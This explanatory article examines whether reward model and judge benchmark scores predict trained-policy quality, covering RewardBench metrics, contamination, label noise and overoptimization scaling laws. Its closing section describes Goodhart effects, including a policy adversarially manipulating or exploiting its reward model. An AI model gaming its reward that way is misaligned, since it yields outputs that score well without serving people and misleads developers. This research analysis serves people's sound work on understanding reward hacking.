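# Whether reward model and judge benchmark scores predict the quality of the trained policy

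## What reward models and judges are used for, and what their scores should predict

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers use this score late in training, when they shape how a language model responds to people. They can use it to pick the best of several answers, to label examples for further training, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries different answers and adjusts to the scores they get. A language-model judge does similar work, but it is a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade answers, and it gives its verdict in writing. The policy is the language model that produces the answers and, in most uses, learns from the scores.

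Reward models are useful because it is hard to write a rule for what makes an answer good, while most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described a recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that later work adapted. They first trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to tune the language model, called the policy, to get higher scores from the reward model. Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. This shows that a learned score can improve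 a policy, but not that a reward model with a better test result improves it more.

### From preferences to a score

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

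If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its word-predicting output with a small layer that produces a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the chosen answer. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so training raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

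*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, because adding a constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because the loss never compares answers to different prompts. A score of 2.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 2.5 from one reward model can't be read as better than a 1.5 from another.

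The score is also a proxy. Developers want answers that people value, and the reward model learns to estimate which answers those are. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the preferences of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. Some of the misses reflect disagreement among the people themselves. Experiments on reward models need something to treat as the truth, usually called the gold reward. It may be the votes of real users, or a second, typically larger reward model that stands in for people because querying it costs less than paying them.

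A judge needs no score-producing layer. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, in which the judge is given the user's question and two answers. The judge is told to compare the answers impartially on helpfulness, accuracy and several other qualities, then write a short explanation followed by a letter that stands for the first answer, the second or a tie. Developers who want a number rather than a preference can ask for a rating instead, but ratings can fail to show which answer is better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, asked judges to rate answers one at a time from 1 to 10 and found that they tended to give the same rating to several of the four candidates.

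### What each use takes from the scores

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. Since only the top-scoring answer is used, mistakes in how the reward model orders the other n − 1 answers don't affect the result.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, give a clear example of how a reward model produces those pairs. They took 8,000 prompts and had one policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write 16 answers to each. Each reward model under test scored all 128,000 answers. The highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one (the same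 rank for every reward model, so that luck in the draw could not favour any of them). The reward model's work ends there. DPO then adjusts the policy to minimize

−log σ( β · [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))] )

where π is the probability that the policy in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting policy, β is a constant that the developer sets, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. In effect the policy makes the chosen answer relatively more likely than it was, and the rejected one relatively less. The scores enter only through the ordering. A pair whose answers differ by 0.1 counts exactly as much as a pair whose answers differ by 5.

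In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then generates the next batch, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the answers can be quite unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that estimate. PPO makes the answer's words more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and limits how much a single update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's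 score, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation.

Both algorithms normally work with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. In PPO it comes straight off the reward:

reward = r(prompt, answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their PPO runs. At that value, the penalty is half a point of reward for an answer that the policy has become e^10 (about 22,000) times more likely to write. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

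An invented example shows how much these uses can differ. Three reward models score the same four answers to one prompt. For DPO, the pair here is each model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.

| Reward model | Scores of answers 1 to 4 | Best-of-4 keeps | DPO pair | GRPO advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1, 2, 3, 6 | answer 4 | 4 over 1 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| Q | 3, 2, 1, 6 | answer 4 | 4 over 3 | 0, −0.53, −1.07, 1.60 |
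| R | 1, 2, 3, 3.1 | answer 4 | 4 over 1 | −1.50, −0.32, 0.85, 0.97 |

The three reward models are interchangeable for best-of-4. For DPO, Q differs from the other two because it would train the policy to avoid answer 3, while P and R would train it to avoid answer 1. P and R put the answers in the same order and produce the same pair, but they change the policy in noticeably different ways in GRPO. Answer 3 gets no push under P, but nearly as strong a push as answer 4 under R. A test that checks only whether the better answer gets the higher score would give P and R the same result.

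The overall scale of the scores can also matter. Doubling all of P's scores would not change the table, but in PPO it would halve the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward, unless the developer rescales the scores first.

### The question

Frick and colleagues describe the ultimate test of a reward model as the question "Does the reward model lead to good post-RLHF language model performance?" Someone choosing among reward models or judges needs to know, more exactly, whether their order by benchmark score matches their order by the quality of the resulting policies or selected answers. Testing this means holding the starting policy, prompts and algorithm fixed, using each evaluator to produce one policy (or, for best-of-n, one set of selected answers), and measuring quality in a way that doesn't depend on the evaluators.

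Comparing trained policies shows little about the reward models if one was used to train a strong starting policy on good prompts and another a weak one on poor prompts. Frick and colleagues kept everything identical except the reward model and had users vote on the resulting policies. Malik and colleagues also started every PPO run from the same policy and used the same prompts, but they reported the best intermediate checkpoint over several training settings and measured quality as an average over nine standard tasks. Their approach is closer to measuring how good a policy a developer can get from a reward model with some tuning. Both approaches are reasonable, but they may give different results for the same reward models.

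A correct ranking also doesn't show that the reward models are useful. A benchmark could rank ten reward models perfectly even if all ten made the policy worse.

The ranking of reward models on a benchmark may not match the ranking of the policies trained with them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that a higher score on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, did not necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a chat evaluation scored by a language-model judge. For judges that supply the reward, *R-Align* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the accuracy of their verdicts and the performance of the trained policies.

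### Measuring the match

Studies usually express the match between benchmark score and policy quality as a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks in place of the raw values, so only the order counts. Kendall correlation is the share of evaluator pairs that the two measures order the same way, minus the share that they order differently. For all three, 1 is perfect agreement, −1 is perfect reversal, and values near 0 mean that one measure is little help in predicting the other (for Pearson, at least by a straight line).

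The choice of correlation measure can change the conclusion. Suppose four reward models have benchmark scores of 10, 70, 72 and 74, and the policies trained with them score 38, 60, 59 and 58 on some measure of quality. The Pearson correlation is 0.99, which looks like near-perfect prediction, but the Spearman correlation is 0.2 and the Kendall correlation is 0. The Pearson correlation is high almost entirely because of the weakest reward model, which nobody would have picked. The benchmark ranks the other three in reverse order of policy quality. A high correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of evaluators included.

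Despite all this, people rely on benchmarks because testing a reward model directly, by training a policy with it, is so expensive. Malik and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to run their benchmark on a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and about 30 minutes for one with 70 billion. Each of their PPO runs tested one reward model under one configuration and took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. They could benchmark more than a hundred reward models but ran PPO with only 17. Frick and colleagues also collected 12,190 human votes over six days, and tested only nine reward models because of the cost.

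Each data point in a test of a benchmark requires a full training run, which limits how well anyone can know whether the benchmark works. With nine reward models, a measured Pearson correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.96, by the usual Fisher approximation, which treats the nine as a random sample of reward models.

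## What the leaderboards and human-agreement tests measure

The published scores that people use to choose a reward model or judge come from two kinds of test. Leaderboards such as RewardBench give the evaluator prepared answers of differing quality and report how often it prefers the better one. Human-agreement tests compare the evaluator's verdicts with those of people who graded the same answers. Both scores depend heavily on where the answers and labels came from.

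### RewardBench

Before RewardBench, developers usually tested reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) noted in *RewardBench* that accuracy on these datasets tops out at 60–70% because the annotators often disagreed. For their benchmark, they looked instead for pairs with a clear reason to prefer one answer, such as a bug or a factual error in the other.

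Their benchmark has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and wins if the chosen one scores higher, so random scores would win 50% of the time. There are four main sections:

- Chat (358 prompts) mostly sets a strong model's answer against a weak model's, for example GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model.
- Chat Hard (456) includes many rejected answers that are well written but respond to a slightly different request.
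- Safety (740) mostly pairs refusals with harmful answers, but also has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words in them, where the helpful answer should win.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs working code with buggy code, and reference solutions to math problems with a model's wrong ones.

A fifth section, made up of older preference data, counts half as much as the others. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the best model in the paper, got its total like this:

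(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

Totals can hide differences that matter for training. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat got 76.3 overall on Safety, but on the harmless prompts with alarming words it scored the helpful answer higher only 41.6% of the time. A policy trained on its scores would probably learn to refuse harmless questions. Starling-RM-34B got 96.9 on Chat, but on one group of Chat Hard pairs, in which the rejected answer responds to a similar prompt instead of the one given, it scored the on-topic answer higher only 31.3% of the time, well below chance.

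Lambert and colleagues didn't claim that their scores predict training results. They called measuring how the scores correlate with usefulness in RLHF "a crucial next step" and said experiments with best-of-n sampling and PPO had begun. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's online course describes this kind of accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy".

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released a harder successor in June 2025 and published it at ICLR in 2026. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked a chatbot. In five of the six domains, the evaluator must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, has several right answers per question and its own scoring rule.

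| Domain | Prompts | Where the wrong answers came from | How the builders checked the labels | Top model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | Models' own mistakes, or instructions to add subtle errors | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Models' own mistakes | A program tested the constraint | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Models' own mistakes | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 |
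| Safety | 450 | Both | Rubrics and human annotation | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to an altered prompt | A manual check of the method, not of every item | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Instructions to the model | Manual check | 81.2 |

The last column shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads Malik and colleagues' table with an average of 84.1. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a judge almost ten times as large, came second with 82.1. The Skywork model came out in July 2025, so the table dates from then at the earliest, and newer models may since have scored higher.

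A gap of 2 points is hard to interpret. The total is an unweighted average of the six domains, so one question on precise instruction following counts three times as much as one in Focus. Because some domains have so few questions, the leader's total has a 95% interval of about ±2 points, by the usual binomial estimate. Comparing the two models question by question would measure the gap more precisely, because both were tested on the same questions.

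Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Some of that drop comes from having to beat three wrong answers instead of one. A model that beats any single wrong answer 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

Malik and colleagues also found a sign that developers had tuned their reward models to the first RewardBench. Scores on the two versions of the benchmark agreed less closely for other people's models than for ones Malik and colleagues had trained themselves, which they read as possible "metric capture". If developers chose data and settings that raised their RewardBench score, that score would rise more than the underlying ability and would be a worse guide to performance on a new test. But the outside models also vary more in design. Malik and colleagues trained theirs with one code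 library and a few datasets, and deliberately made some bad ones by flipping the preference labels. Bad models that score poorly on both tests could raise the correlation by themselves. The weaker agreement among outside models suggests tuning, but it doesn't show how much took place.

Scores reported for the same benchmark may not be comparable either. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each language-model judge, one asking it to pick among the four answers and one asking it to rate each answer separately, and reported whichever worked better. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a paper on instructions for judges, leaves out Ties, uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases to develop its method, and tests on the rest. Leaving out Ties would by itself move Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from sixth place to third in Malik and colleagues' table.

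### Agreement with human raters

The simplest way to check a judge against people is raw agreement, the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same verdict. This can be high by luck. Suppose a judge and a person each mark 80% of answers as correct, and they agree on 74% of the answers. If both had marked answers at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

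κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19, which counts as slight agreement. If each rater had marked half the answers as correct, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48.

Disagreement between people limits how high a judge can score. Suppose each person gives the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two people then agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A judge that is always right agrees with each of them 90% of the time. So a judge with 82% agreement is about as accurate as a person, and one with 90% may be perfect.

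Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used people's agreement with one another as the standard for 54 judges. They collected 1,994 answers to questions with known reference answers, and three annotators graded each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched the reference. To pass the first step, a judge's grades needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human grade, and 36 judges managed this. For the second step, they calculated the judge's kappa with each annotator, averaged the three and compared the result with the agreement among the annotators:

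z = (judge's average κ − human average κ) / standard deviation of the human κ values

The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801. Han and colleagues called a judge human-like if its z was between −1 and 1, and 23 judges qualified. Another four had a z above 1, so they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators typically agreed with each other. Han and colleagues leave open whether these four are more reliable or oversimplify. Both an accurate judge and one that merely shares the annotators' common mistakes can get such a result, as the 90% example shows.

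The pass mark is less reliable than it looks. Three annotators make only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. The published z-scores also don't fit a human average of 0.801. A judge with a kappa of 0.780 has a z of −0.04, which would put the human average near 0.78. Han and colleagues say they recalculated the human average for each judge, which may explain the difference.

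It's also unclear how useful these statistics are to a developer who wants to train a policy. Han and colleagues describe a judge that consistently grades 0.3 points too low, with a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. That judge would badly understate how many of a system's answers are correct, but it might still work well as a reward in GRPO, because subtracting the group's average removes any error that is the same for every answer. More worryingly, a judge could score well on the test and still be a poor reward. Its correlation across 1,994 different cases can be high because it recognizes which questions a system answered well and which it failed completely. In training, the judge has to tell apart several answers to the same question, and neither step of the test isolates that ability.

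A judge that does well on one kind of question may not do well on another. MT-Bench helped establish language-model judges in 2023. According to Han and colleagues, it found that strong judges could approximate people's preferences in general chat, although the order and length of the answers biased their verdicts. JudgeBench, from 2024, uses difficult pairs of answers, one of them objectively correct, on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Many strong judges did only slightly better than chance on these pairs.

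Judges have improved since then. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) cites a JudgeBench score of 80.9% for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model. JudgeBench's labels don't depend on anyone's preferences, so differences in taste don't limit how high a judge can score. But JudgeBench can only cover questions with checkable answers, so a developer can learn little from a high score about how the judge would reward tone or helpfulness.

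### Reused prompts and contamination

RewardBench took many of its prompts from tests that developers also use to measure trained policies, such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. This overlap makes it harder to show that a benchmark predicts training results. A reward model that has memorized answers to those prompts will do well on the benchmark and may also steer a policy toward the right answers on the same prompts. The benchmark would then seem to predict policy quality, but might not do so on new prompts. Malik and colleagues made sure that none of their prompts overlapped with twenty common evaluations. They also note that RM-Bench and two other reward model benchmarks reuse RewardBench's prompts, so good scores on all of them are not independent confirmation.

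Widely shared prompts are also more likely to end up in training data, a problem called contamination. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), at the company Skywork, trained reward models on only 80,000 preference pairs, and one of them ranked first on RewardBench. They reported that their data had also improved many other top-ranked models. Nathan Lambert showed in a GitHub note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, that the data overlapped with the benchmark. The overlap came from prompts generated by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and he thought Meta had likely trained the model on some of the original prompts.

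Lambert's script looked for prompts that shared a run of at least seven words. His counts total 673 matches, including 233 in a math subset of 447 prompts. The script could count a prompt more than once, so fewer than 673 prompts may have leaked. It compared only the prompts, not the answers. The maintainers have frozen the leaderboard, and its Hugging Face page now carries a warning that many of the top models trained on contaminated data.

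A reward model can be good even if its training data was contaminated. Skywork released a second version of its data without the overlapping examples, and the 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on it scored 75.3 on RewardBench 2, against 75.8 for the original. The leak may have raised the original model's RewardBench score, but it doesn't explain how well the model does on new prompts.

Word matching misses paraphrased questions. When Skywork published its second generation of reward models without the training data, Wang checked for overfitting another way. The 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an odd instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Neither change affects which answer is correct, so accuracy should have stayed about the same.

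| Skywork version (base model) | Points lost | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v2-40M (Llama 3.1 8B) | 13.6 | 80.5% | 66.9% |
| v2 (Qwen3 8B) | 5.9 | 69.5% | 63.6% |
| v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.8 | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| v0.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.5 | 58.5% | 53.0% |
| v2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 4.6 | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The v2-40M model, which Skywork trained on the most data, lost its whole lead over the ordinary v2 model built on Llama. Wang takes this as evidence that v2-40M had overfitted to the format of these questions, but not as proof that it had trained on the benchmark. The two models' drops differ by about 14 questions. The ordinary Llama v2, which had the smallest drop of the five, is at the top of Malik and colleagues' table.

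### Damaged answers

The easiest way to get an answer that is certainly wrong is to add an error to a correct one. The code pairs in RewardBench use this method, and the two versions often differ by only one or two tokens (words or pieces of words). For the Focus category in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had a language model change each prompt slightly, then used answers to the changed prompts as wrong answers to the original prompts.

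LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations*, the announcement of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, criticizes this practice, arguing that such pairs are biased and don't represent the answers a reward model sees during RLHF. In training, the policy writes all the answers itself, usually without being told to make a mistake. Spotting a planted bug is useful, but it may not help much in choosing between two reasonable answers that differ in many small ways.

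The results on RewardBench 2 fit this concern. The leading model scores 98.4 on Focus but only 77.6 on Math and 66.3 on precise instruction following, where all the wrong answers are models' own mistakes. The subsets also cover different subjects, so this comparison can't separate the effect of planted errors from the difficulty of the task.

A pair can reveal the right answer even without deliberate damage. In RewardBench's easiest chat subset, the prompt and chosen answer together average 2,283 characters, against 646 for the prompt and rejected answer, according to the leaderboard page. Always choosing the longer answer would work very well there. On the dangerous requests, the right answer is usually a short refusal, so always choosing the shorter answer would work just as well. The Safety domain of RewardBench 2 may have a similar weakness. Malik and colleagues describe its items as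 one answer that declines the request and three that comply. If every item follows that pattern, a reward model that always preferred refusals would get every item right.

### Noisy labels

Wrong labels lower the scores of good evaluators and also make it harder to tell them apart. If a share e of the labels in a set of pairs is wrong at random, an evaluator with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

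a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

Two evaluators that are right 90% and 80% of the time score 10 points apart on a test with no wrong labels. If 30% of the labels are wrong, they score 66% and 62%, and a perfect evaluator scores 70%, which is about where accuracy topped out on the older preference datasets. A 4-point difference on such a dataset can therefore reflect a 10-point difference in true accuracy.

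Labels from language models are cheaper, but their errors may not be random. In the Factuality domain of RewardBench 2, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, and people only spot-checked the results. An evaluator would gain points for missing the same errors as those two models and lose points for catching them. LMArena's announcement raises the same objection to labels from a language-model judge, even when people verify them afterwards. Its alternative is real users' votes, which bring back the problem of disagreement between people.

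### Saturation

A benchmark becomes less useful as the best models approach a perfect score. Ai2, the research institute that led *RewardBench*, ranked Starling-RM-34B first in its March 2024 launch post. That model scored 81.4 in the paper's table, which ArmoRM-Llama3-8B already led with 89.0. By July 2025 the record had risen from 95.1% to 97.8%, according to Wang. If every prompt counted equally, that last increase would reduce the number of mistakes from about 146 to 66. With so few mistakes left, mislabelled pairs and leaked prompts can easily determine the order of the top models.

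Stanford AIMS Lab's database of evaluation results lists RewardBench as saturated and RewardBench 2 as not saturated. But two of RewardBench 2's six domains have little room for improvement, since the leading model scores 96.7 out of 100 on Safety and 98.4 on Focus. Future differences between the top models will have to come from the other four domains, three of which have fewer than 200 prompts each.

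## Why a more accurate reward model can still mislead a policy

A reward model with high accuracy on a benchmark could still produce a bad policy, even if every label was right, no prompt had leaked, and the answers came from the policy that the developer wanted to train. Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly, but the effect on the policy depends heavily on which answers it misranks.

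### If the errors were random noise

There is one simple case in which accuracy tells a developer everything. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse a reward model whose score is

reward = gold + noise

where gold is the true quality of the answer. Gold and noise both follow normal distributions (bell curves). The noise is independent of gold, so the reward model is as likely to overrate a bad answer as a good one.

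Let ρ be the correlation between reward and gold over the policy's answers. To find the accuracy, take two random answers and look at the difference in their gold and the difference in their reward. The reward model is right when both differences have the same sign. Each difference follows a normal distribution, and the correlation between them is again ρ. After rescaling both to a standard deviation of 1, they can be written as

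gold difference = U
reward difference = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) · V

where U and V are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On a graph, the point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The gold difference is positive in one half of the graph. The reward difference is positive in another half, which is turned away from the first by an angle of arccos ρ. The signs disagree in two wedges of that angle, which together take up arccos(ρ)/π of the full circle. So

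accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Wen and colleagues write the accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but their integral equals this standard formula.

The same ρ determines how much the policy improves. If selection or training raises the average reward, a share ρ² of the increase is a real gain in gold, and the rest is noise. Best-of-n sampling with the reward model produces a share ρ of the gain it would produce with a perfect one.

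| Accuracy | ρ | Share of the reward gain that is real (ρ²) | Gold gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 35% | 1.04 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% | 1.68 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 98% | 1.74 |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 1.77 |

The improvement measured by a reward model with 75% accuracy is twice the actual improvement, but the actual improvement is still 71% of what is possible. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% makes little difference.

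If all reward models were like this, accuracy would rank them perfectly, since the more accurate one would have the higher ρ and would select better answers at every n. Overoptimization couldn't happen either, because the expected gold score would rise linearly with the reward.

### Errors among the highest-scored answers

Real errors may not be spread so evenly. Suppose a policy has ten equally likely answers to a prompt, numbered by their gold rewards from 1 to 10. Reward model S scores answers 1, 2 and 3 above answers 4, 5 and 6, but otherwise ranks the answers correctly. Reward model T ranks them all correctly except answer 1, the worst, which it scores highest. Each model gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong, so both are 80% accurate. The table shows the average gold reward of the answer that each would select.

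| Answers drawn | Selected by S | Selected by T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 6.61 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 8.13 | 6.03 |
| 16 | 9.78 | 2.64 |
| 64 | 10.00 | 1.01 |

T looks almost as good as S with two draws, but with 64 draws, answer 1 is nearly always among them and T nearly always picks it. Online reinforcement learning with T would also push the policy toward answer 1, since no other answer gets a higher reward.

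A less accurate reward model can do much better than T. One that reversed the order of the six worst answers would be only 67% accurate, yet best-of-64 would still average 10.00. How T compares with random scores also depends on the amount of optimization. Random scores would give 5.50 at every n, and T does better than that at best-of-4 but far worse at best-of-16.

T's mistake affects a tenth of the policy's answers, so a developer would probably notice it. Rarer mistakes are more worrying. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above all others. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-16 would select a flawed answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning could teach the policy to write only flawed answers, and its KL divergence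 from the starting policy could still be just ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

### Overoptimization curves

The gold reward rises and then falls under T, and the same happens with real reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues as the gold reward, and labelled whichever answer in a pair it scored higher as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each one while tracking the gold reward.

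They plotted gold against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence has a formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. These two curves fitted the gain in gold:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly it curves back down. By these formulas, best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses the entire gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses the entire gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but they tested the best-of-n formula beyond the data they used to choose it, which went up to n = 1,000, and it predicted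 the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could gain more from them before overoptimization set in. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

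Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A developer who knows that a reward model is safe up to a KL divergence of 6 in best-of-n therefore doesn't know the safe limit for PPO. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the reward model's own score, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

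One of their results supports the use of benchmarks. They suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of size or amount of training data, and they found weak evidence for this at best-of-1,000. But all their reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so the models probably made similar kinds of mistakes. Models on a public leaderboard have much less in common. Wen and colleagues also found exceptions among ten reward models that differed only in how many training labels were flipped. At similar accuracy, the gold score held steady in some best-of-n runs and fell in others.

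Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO-style training, with GPT-4-judged win rates in place of the gold reward.

The models in Gao and colleagues' experiments are now very old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution and gives an upper limit:

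gain in gold ≤ σ √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data impose a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even a perfect learner can at best pick the best of those, and the best of m normal draws is roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average. Once K exceeds ln(2pM), a bigger KL budget can't raise the overall limit.

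Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward each reached in best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the data can't distinguish the two for that model, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern held even when random noise flipped a third of the labels. More data helps, but slowly, because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4. They used no human labels and trained no policies. Instead, they imitated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to the high-scoring answers they had already sampled.

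### Kinds of Goodhart effect

Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, usually put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which this can happen, and Gao and colleagues applied them to reward models:

- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, as in Wen and colleagues' model. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best.
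- Extremal: optimization leads to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where high scores no longer go with high quality. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.
- Causal: the reward model relies on something that accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
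- Adversarial: the policy actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that the regressional effect is the easiest to deal with, because we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount a high score. The discounted score is a more accurate estimate of the answer's quality. But if the noise is equally large for every answer, discounting the scores doesn't change their order, so best-of-n selects the same answer.

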